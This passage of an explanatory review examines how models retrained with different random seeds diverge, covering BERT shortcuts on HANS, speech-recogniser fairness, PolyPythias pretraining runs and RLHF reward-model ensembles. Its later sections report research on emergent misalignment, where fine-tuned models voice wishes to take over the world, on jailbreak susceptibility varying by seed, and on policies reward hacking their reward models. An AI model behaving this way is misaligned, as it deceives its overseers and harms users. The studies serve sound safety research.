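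In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) checked whether such models process sentences differently. They took the ten models with the best scores on the lexical-overlap pairs and the ten with the worst. They then joined, or stitched, the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured the combined network's accuracy on MNLI. If two models represent sentences the same way at the join, the second model's later layers should be able to use the output of the first model's early layers.

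Stitching models together in the early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever models were combined. After about three-quarters of the layers, combining a good model with a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while combining two from the same group still had almost no effect. A second measure, based on statistical similarities in the networks' internal activity, also separated the groups only in the later layers. The models appear to process text similarly through most of their layers and diverge near the end.

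This evidence from ordinary MNLI sentences, rather than HANS, supports the claim that the best and worst models use different methods. It is less useful for checking the number of basins, because Brown and colleagues left out the 80 models between the extremes. Their results are compatible with either two distinct types or a gradual range. Their models also came from the same set of 100, so the finding does not show that another set of runs would divide the same way.

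### How much better training would remove

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning BERT could be unstable, with some runs failing outright. If the same instability caused the divergence on HANS, more careful training might remove it. Jordan measured the instability by fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. After removing test-set noise, Jordan estimated the true standard deviation in accuracy at 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large.

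For BERT-base, the 15% of runs with the highest validation scores beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 points, so choosing a good seed barely helped. For BERT-large, the runs with the best validation scores also did better on the test data, which Jordan had not found for fully trained image classifiers. But the bad BERT-large runs also had low validation scores, so this instability is not underspecification.

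Instability seems to depend heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on a range of language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 points (variance 18.2) on RTE, a small inference task, and about 3.6 points (variance 12.8) on COPA, a small test of cause and effect. No seed was consistently better across tasks, not even 42, which some practitioners believe to be lucky.

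The HANS experiments do not fit this pattern well. McCoy and colleagues used BERT-base, the more stable network, and a large training set. D'Amour and colleagues used BERT-large, but their 100 models scored within a point of one another on held-out pairs from the training genres, so none of the runs had failed in the ordinary sense. Mosbach and colleagues recommend stabilising BERT-large by raising the learning rate gradually at the start, training for longer with smaller steps and correcting a bias in the optimiser. These changes can prevent failed runs, but there is no obvious reason they would make a model rely on grammar rather than word overlap when both give the same held-out accuracy.

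Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again but trained only the final classifier at first, which gave every run a more similar starting point for the rest of training. The runs no longer divided clearly into basins, but their HANS scores changed only slightly, so making the weights more alike did little to improve the models' grammar. A more direct test would be to repeat the 100 fine-tunings with Mosbach's changes and see whether scores on subject-object swaps still varied as widely.

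Better pretraining may help more. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer and with slightly different settings. It did significantly better on the lexical-overlap pairs, and its runs did not form clear groups.

### Later and larger models

Recent work still finds that BERT relies on shortcuts after training on MNLI. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and searched for shortcuts automatically, without naming any in advance. They rediscovered two shortcuts, relying on word overlap and treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

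Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to propose shortcuts, then edited sentences to remove each one while preserving the meaning. If the edit lowered the classifier's confidence in the label associated with the shortcut, they concluded that the classifier relied on that shortcut. They confirmed nine of ten shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Retraining only the last layer on data that balanced these shortcuts raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points, which suggests that the networks already contained some of the necessary information.

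Zhang and Pavlick tested a much larger model, Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it on varying amounts of MNLI data, then trained it further on either more MNLI pairs or synthetic pairs written by another copy of Llama. They expected the synthetic data to strengthen the overlap shortcut, but found no consistent effect. Further training on real MNLI pairs usually raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on synthetic ones. Because the experiment varied the training data rather than the seed, it doesn't show whether larger models differ as much between seeds as BERT does. Llama-2 is also old by 2026 standards.

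Despite its size, Llama still learned the word-overlap shortcut when the training data favoured it. Zhang and Pavlick built one set of synthetic pairs in which every entailment, and no other pair, had full word overlap. As they trained Llama on this set, its accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut fell towards zero.

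## Speech and language models retrained in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have used different random seeds to retrain models that are newer than BERT and mostly larger. They usually train only a few copies because each run costs more. The most thorough of these studies is on speech recognition.

### Six runs of one speech recogniser

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which transcribes recordings. Its encoder turns sound into a sequence of short frames, and a projector compresses them into fewer "audio tokens". A language model with about two billion weights then produces the transcript from these tokens. The researchers trained only the projector and a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the language model.

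Every run started from the same released weights, so the seed affected only the order of the training examples and the pattern of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. This should produce less variation than training from scratch.

The researchers trained six models with different seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. They measured each model's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of sentences recorded by volunteers.

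Of the six models, the one with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so an engineer who chose by validation score would have deployed the worst model for Common Voice. With six models, this would happen one time in six even if the two rankings were unrelated, so it isn't evidence that a better validation score makes a model worse elsewhere.

Harder recordings account for some of the extra variation. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on harder ones from the same collection and 18.6% on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that most of the increase comes from switching to a new source.

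They also trained a version with eight billion weights, using three seeds. Its error rates varied by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The range across three runs is typically about two-thirds of the range across six, which explains part of the drop from 8.57 to 2.66, but three runs are too few to show whether the larger model is more consistent.

### Unequal error rates across groups of speakers

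Speech recognisers often make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Researchers usually measure the difference on one trained model, so Ginjala and colleagues asked how much it would change if they trained the model again. They used Fair-Speech, a set of 26,471 recordings with labels for the speaker's ethnicity, gender, age, first language and socioeconomic status. Their main measure was the normalised gap between ethnic groups:

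normalised gap = (highest group error rate − lowest group error rate) / overall error rate

If the group error rates range from 12% to 24% and the overall rate is 16%, the normalised gap is 0.75. Dividing by the overall rate makes it easier to compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones.

Black speakers had the highest error rate at every compression setting the researchers tried, which suggests that retraining would not remove the disparity. The size of the disparity was much less stable, with the error rate for Black speakers spanning 4.68 points across the six seeds. The 95% interval that would normally be reported for a single run, calculated by resampling the recordings, was only 1.76 points wide.

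To judge whether the seed's effect was large, Ginjala and colleagues compared it with the effect of a deliberate design choice, the number of frames the projector compresses into each audio token. They tried values from 3 to 8, which give the language model from 168 down to 63 tokens for every ten seconds of speech. Stronger compression leaves less acoustic detail, which they expected to harm the speakers the system already understood worst.

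For the main comparison, they trained nine models, using the same three seeds at each of three compression settings. Let yᵢⱼ be the normalised gap at compression setting i with seed j. The analysis divides it into four parts:

yᵢⱼ = m + cᵢ + sⱼ + rᵢⱼ

Here m is the average of all nine gaps, cᵢ is the average effect of the compression setting, sⱼ is the average effect of the seed, and rᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The seed's share of the variation is then:

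seed share = 3 Σ sⱼ² / Σ (yᵢⱼ − m)²

The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation, compression for 8.3%, and the remaining 6.4% was left unexplained by either alone. If the nine gaps were unrelated random numbers, these shares would average 25%, 25% and 50%. The seed's share can be this large only if seeds that give a wide gap at one compression setting also tend to give one at the other two. The differences between seeds are therefore systematic, at least among these three.

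The statistical support is weaker than the paper reports. Ginjala and colleagues give p = 0.009 for the seed's effect, from a test that shuffles the seed labels separately within each compression setting. Three seeds and three settings allow only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. Six of these just rename the seeds, which leaves the result unchanged, so the p-value cannot be lower than 6/216, or about 0.028.

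The choice of measure also favoured finding a large seed effect. The researchers chose the normalised gap between ethnic groups before seeing any results, but they planned to keep it as the main measure only if the seed's standard deviation was at least 1.5 times that of compression. The ratio was 2.82. For the gaps between genders and between age groups, compression accounted for 87.5% and 90.8% of the variation, so the seed does not always matter more than the design.

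### Noise, overall accuracy and dropout

The runs scored nearly equally on LibriSpeech, so it is unlikely that any of them failed. A formal test also found no outliers on Common Voice, although such a test has little power to detect them with only six models.

Noise from the choice of test recordings does not explain the spread across seeds. The researchers enlarged the test set of speakers with different accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 and calculated the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. The interval for a single model's ratio became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219.

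Overall accuracy is a more serious alternative explanation. A run that makes more mistakes for everyone could also have a wider gap, without treating any group differently. This explains most of the result for accents, where the ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate. Adjusting for that rate left only 4% of the variance across seeds. For the normalised gap between ethnic groups, the correlation was 0.31 and 81% of the variance remained, so overall accuracy does not explain most of the main result.

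The researchers then repeated four of the runs without dropout. The standard deviation of the main measure was still 78% of its earlier value, so the order of the training examples is probably the main cause. They do not claim it is the only cause, because they did not control small differences in how graphics processors add up numbers.

### More hours and more varied recordings

Ginjala and colleagues repeated the experiment with 960 hours of training data, adding 500 hours of more varied LibriSpeech recordings. The seed had produced a larger standard deviation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours, but did so in six with 960 hours. On the main measure, the seed's standard deviation was 1.08 times that of compression.

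Those comparisons could change because the seed matters less or because compression matters more. In another of their results, the seed's effect shrank on at least one measure, the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among ethnic groups. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio between two systems would take five runs of each system with 460 hours of training data, but only one with 960 hours. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation must have fallen by more than half.

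The amount of data alone does not explain the improvement. The standard deviation across seeds rose by 37% when the researchers went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, and by 20% on the main measure when they trained for three epochs instead of one. More varied recordings may have helped by providing more evidence about which features of speech stay reliable across speakers, much as Koh and colleagues suggested for datasets with many sources. A direct test of variety, with the number of recordings held constant, was inconclusive.

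### A threshold for comparing two systems

When two speech recognisers are each trained once, their normalised gaps may differ simply because one had a luckier seed. The results from the six seeds allow a rough calculation of how large the difference must be before that explanation becomes unlikely.

The standard deviation of the normalised gap across the six seeds was σ = 0.108. If two systems are equally fair on average and both vary by this amount, the variance of the difference between one run of each is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Its standard deviation is therefore √2 × σ, or about 0.153. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, 95% of such differences will be smaller than 1.96 standard deviations:

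threshold = 1.96 × √2 × 0.108 ≈ 0.30

For a system with an overall error rate of 16%, a normalised gap of 0.30 means that error rates for the best-served and worst-served groups differ by 4.8 percentage points. A single run of each of two systems could support a claim that one is fairer only if the two systems differed by more than that.

Averaging n runs of each system lowers the threshold to 1.96 × σ × √(2/n), so four runs of each would halve it to 0.15. But σ is uncertain, and with six runs its 95% interval puts the single-run threshold anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Ginjala and colleagues say their figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude and advise others to estimate the spread for their own training set-up.

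### How language models diverge during pretraining

The speech experiment did not vary pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released a collection of small language models that researchers can use to study how pretraining runs differ. It contains ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with checkpoints saved throughout training. The runs at each size differ only in their starting weights and in the order and grouping of their training text.

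A text generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities across five of the ten seeds at each size. If two models assign probabilities p(t) and q(t) to token t after the same text, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

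KL(p, q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

The sum, taken over all possible tokens, is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of models and over 4,662 positions in held-out text, and found four phases.

| Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
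| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, regardless of context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Probabilities that begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | Increasingly accurate use of context | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

The models got steadily better at predicting text throughout training, even while they were diverging from one another. The smallest models never reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

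One would expect some reconvergence, because all models that predicted text perfectly would match the true probabilities and therefore each other. As models approach that limit, they can disagree less on text like their training data. Similarly, two accurate classifiers can disagree on only a few held-out cases. Neither limit guarantees that models will agree on unfamiliar inputs.

On held-out text, models from different seeds agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they agreed less at the end of training than at the start. Rare words have little effect on a model's average score, so training does little to determine how the model treats them.

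### Stable averages and different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the PolyPythias models on multiple-choice questions and found that average accuracy at each size was mostly consistent across seeds. They describe language modelling as "largely stable". To see whether the models also gave the same answers, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

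Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. On a test with four equally common answers, two models would agree by chance on 25% of questions, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Models this small get many questions wrong, so their disagreement is only weak evidence that they learned different rules, as it was with the ObjectNet pictures.

Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were much less accurate than the others. Their training loss also spiked, so an engineer would have noticed the problem without a stress test. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of these runs in their comparison. This strengthens the evidence that large models reconverge more strongly, because an unstable run should have made the largest models less alike.

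Results on gender bias varied a lot across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and unreliable tests rather than to real differences between models. The MultiBERTs experiments had found similarly wide variation and linked much of it to the pretraining seed, so it is unclear how widely their explanation applies.

Larger models also have stable average scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with seven billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores exceeded one percentage point on only two of 13 standard tests, the two with the fewest questions.

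Much of this small variation may be noise. The models averaged 70.1% on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. By Jordan's formula, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.46 points on that test, and the observed standard deviation was 0.21. By the same calculation, noise could explain the whole spread on nine of the other 12 tests. But all 13 tests measure ordinary ability, and none targets a known shortcut, so the results provide little evidence about how the ten models would behave after a shift.

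How much retrained models appear to vary depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when the runs saw the same data in the same order, but HellaSwag scores and perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, were relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with three billion weights. Average accuracy across three seeds was 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. An extra stage of training on artificial sequences raised that average by nearly two points every time, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with one run could have concluded that it harmed the model's grammar or that it helped.

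Very little randomness is enough to make training runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-weight model five times with new starting weights, five times with a new data order, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. If the two effects had added up independently, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Jordan had similarly found that a tiny change to one starting weight in an image classifier had almost the same effect as a new seed.

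### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training recipes, such as different ways of selecting the data, before retraining one with new random seeds. That recipe's three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any recipe they had tried.

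The low-scoring run did not answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It also did much worse on logic questions. An ordinary test reveals both problems, so the seed mattered mainly because it made comparisons between recipes unreliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each recipe.

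A second phase of training on examples without written reasoning lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. This effect did hold up, because it was estimated from 15 training runs instead of a single pair. The behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to produce was much more stable than accuracy. All three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, with typical reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words.

A statistically significant improvement in one run can disappear when the model is retrained with new seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model with seven billion weights seemed to improve as the training set grew, by the equivalent of 14 questions on a 1,000-question test. One step of the improvement was statistically significant. When the team repeated the experiment with three new seeds, the average scores for the different training-set sizes were within one question of each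 other.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by expressing a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably the effect appears. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with between four billion and 671 billion weights, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They nearly always repeated the procedure with a second seed. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model rated the completions' alignment from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the secure copy's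 average rating minus the insecure copy's. The table gives results for six of the models, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

| Model | Weights | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
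| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |

Only the first two models became misaligned with both seeds. The next three did so with one seed but not the other. Of the remaining seven, six showed no misalignment with either seed, and the seventh had only one run.

The count of two in 12 makes the seed's effect look clearer than it is. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with its first seed (p = 0.051), and finding a significant result in only one of two runs does not prove that the runs differ. The last row of the table gives clearer evidence of a problem. With the second seed, the copy trained on insecure code was significantly better aligned than the one trained on secure code, while the first seed nearly gave a significant result in the opposite direction. These p-values account for variation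 between completions from the same model, but not between training runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the latest checkpoint without a significant effect had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. The pipeline could therefore produce a model that did nearly as well on the task and remained aligned. But the safe stopping point depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so an engineer who used the first run to choose a stopping point could have trained too long in the second.

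All 12 models became misaligned when they were trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. No checkpoint had both learned at least 90% of the task and stayed aligned. This looks more like a structural failure, because bad medical advice overlaps with the harmful behaviour that the test measures.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models that learn a task equally well can differ in alignment. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, and looked for runs that were better aligned than others without having a higher training loss. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they evaluated more responses. For this model and dataset, the degree of misalignment depended mostly on how well the model had learned the bad advice. They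 compared training loss rather than held-out accuracy, and other changes to the pipeline might have had a larger effect.

Measuring misalignment adds its own uncertainty. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured amount also changes substantially when different judges rate the same responses. Differences between studies may therefore come partly from their tests rather than from the models.

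Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the pretraining seed also affects which prompts a model refuses, even when the pretraining data and safety training are the same.

### What scale changes

Larger models in PolyPythias agreed more closely on ordinary text, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that underspecification depends on the skill as well as the model's size. They trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. The smallest models all failed. At intermediate sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased further, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

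A researcher who trained one model at each size could see the skill appear suddenly, while another using different seeds could see steady improvement. With only one run at each size, a gradual change in the chance of success can look like a threshold. Zhao and colleagues argue that this may explain some of the abrupt gains reported for large language models.

The researchers tested the idea on Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Pretraining dozens of copies was too expensive, so they replaced part of each model's final layers with random weights and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They trained 80 copies of the half-billion-weight model, each with a different random seed, and the copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The distribution of training loss across seeds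 had a single smooth peak, so it did not show these groups. The 1.5-billion-weight model was more consistent on the same mixture, with every copy scoring around or above the level of guessing.

In another experiment, greater size made the runs diverge. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog that can bark has eaten", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary and gives "Has the dog that can bark eaten?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark has eaten?" Every example question in training fit both rules.

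Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most runs with six layers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models were better at applying a rule, but the data had not determined which rule to learn.

This result resembles the earlier finding that BERT models with the same held-out accuracy handle word order differently. It suggests that more capable models can agree more on familiar text and still disagree sharply where the training data allow two different rules. All of these models are tiny by current standards, though. The only models here with hundreds of billions of weights are those in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, where larger models tended to become more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models). With only two seeds per model, that study cannot show whether larger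 models also varied more from run to run.

Cost is the main obstacle to finding out whether retrained language models behave differently. *Pythia* (2023) considered training its models, the largest of which had 12 billion weights, with 25 seeds and estimated that this would cost about $10 million. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models with up to 3.1 billion weights, and notes that such repetition is uncommon. Two recent comparisons it cites, of models with one to eight billion weights, trained each version once.

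Outsiders cannot retrain frontier models because they lack the training data, code and computing power. Fine-tuning is only a partial substitute. Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, but they received only the final model, not earlier checkpoints. They report that Anthropic and Google offered no comparable service for their frontier models. Even unlimited fine-tuning of one released model would not show the variation between pretraining runs, which only the developers can measure.

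## Reward models that agree in validation and disagree when optimised

Developers often finish training a language model by tuning it to give answers that score highly with a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models trained with different random seeds can be equally accurate on held-out data but favour different answers, in which case the choice of seed affects how the tuned language model behaves.

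### From pairs of answers to a score

To collect training data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model r takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)])

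When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of log(1 + exp[r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)]). Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

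Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model, also called the policy, writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to maximise:

average reward − λ × KL(tuned policy, starting policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare language models. λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common algorithm for this step.

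### How optimisation creates the shift

A reward model influences its own later inputs, as does a neural network inside a climate simulation, whereas an image classifier doesn't affect the photographs it receives from a new hospital or camera. Optimisation selects for answers with unusually high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

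The size of the shift is easy to calculate for best-of-n. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence from the original policy is:

KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The integral runs from 0 to 1. The result is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound otherwise. For n = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). For n = 64 it is about 3.17 nats.

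A shift of this size is enough to expose errors that barely affect validation accuracy. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of the policy's answers so much that they score above all the others. If the held-out pairs come from the same policy, only about 2% of them contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. But best-of-16 would return an overrated answer for 15% of prompts, and best-of-64 for 47%. Two reward models could have the same held-out accuracy while each overrating a different 1% of answers.

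### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, tested whether reward models are underspecified. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and three billion weights). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The pretraining seed determined each model's starting weights and which sample of the pretraining text it saw.

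The reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts in one task and the helpfulness of an assistant's replies in another. In the third, they learned from single summaries of news articles instead of pairs, and scored each summary for consistency with its article. Across the three tasks and sizes, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

The researchers then had the reward models choose from the same sets of 16 answers. The table shows how often two models made the same choice.

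| Task | Weights | Held-out accuracy (standard deviation) | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 58% | 41% |
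| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 55% | 44% |

Models from different pretrainings chose different answers more than half the time at every size. Random choices would agree 6% of the time.

These figures overstate the practical difference, because several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. A more informative measure is how highly one reward model scores another's choice. For the largest models judging Reddit summaries, selecting the best of 64 summaries raised the score by 2.21 on the model that made the selection. The gain was 89% as large on models with the same pretraining and 76% as large on models with different pretraining. With two summaries to choose from, the figures were 90% and 76%.

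The nearly constant shares suggest that best-of-n mostly magnifies an existing disagreement. If two models' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.76, the gain measured by the second will be 76% of the gain measured by the first, whatever n is. Some disagreement on ordinary answers is unsurprising, since these reward models misrank roughly 30% of held-out pairs and two such models could disagree on up to 60% of them. Predictive multiplicity, which can occur without any shift, therefore contributes as much to the best-of-n result as the shift does.

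Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, and the disagreement does grow. During training on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each post every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, most when λ was low, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. Some of this fall may instead come from the tuned policy's five summaries being more alike, which would make them harder to rank consistently.

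### What ensembles gained

If reward models overrate different answers, combining their scores should make each model's errors harder to exploit. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so preference data cannot determine a constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt. If that constant differs between reward models, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. Before combining scores, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

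Each ensemble contained five reward models that differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed. Their scores were combined by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The choice of method made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The table gives results for the mean, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the judge preferred the selected or tuned answer to one from the starting policy.

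| Test | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64, largest models (win rate) | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32, largest models (win rate) | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Helpfulness, RLHF with smallest models, λ = 0.05 (judge's score) | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Helpfulness, RLHF with smallest models, λ = 0.025 (judge's score) | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

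The last two rows show reward hacking, in which a policy gets higher scores from errors in its reward model while its answers get worse. Halving the penalty let the policy optimise the reward further, and the judge's score fell in all three cases, though by far the least with the ensemble of different pretrainings. With the largest reward models, that ensemble's results kept improving even at λ = 0.01, while a single model's had begun to decline.

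The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models, but it detected more reward hacking than the first judge. In best-of-n, varying the pretraining seed was significantly better than varying the fine-tuning seed for Reddit summaries (p < 0.001), but the difference was not significant for helpfulness. Varying the pretraining seed also requires pretraining the model several times.

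### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only cancel errors that its members do not share. Suppose model i overrates an answer by b + eᵢ, where all the models share b and the eᵢ are independent with variance σ². The average of n models then overrates the answer by b plus a random error with variance σ²/n, so adding models shrinks the random error but does not change b.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a policy is tuned on an ensemble of n unbiased reward models, its true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n as the ensemble grows. If the reward models share a bias, the policy converges just as reliably to the one that suits their biased average.

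Eisenstein and colleagues found several shared errors by inspecting policies after reinforcement learning:

- **Helpfulness.** About half of the answers came to use a list format, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data.
- **Reddit summaries.** The average length doubled, as did the longest stretch of text shared with the original post.
- **News summaries.** The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual mistakes less likely but also made the summaries less informative.

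Policies tuned with the ensemble had these faults, as did policies tuned with its individual members. Varying the pretraining seed gave almost no advantage on the news task, apparently because every reward model gave high scores to very short outputs.

The faults seem to have different origins. People slightly preferred longer summaries and slightly preferred more copying, so the preference data gave some basis for rewarding both. Optimisation exaggerated these preferences, which is close to a structural failure. The data gave no such basis for rewarding lists, which suggests that a model that neither rewarded nor penalised them could have been just as accurate. Only three of the five members raised the share of lists to about half when used alone, so this effect varied with the seed, but averaging the members did not remove it.

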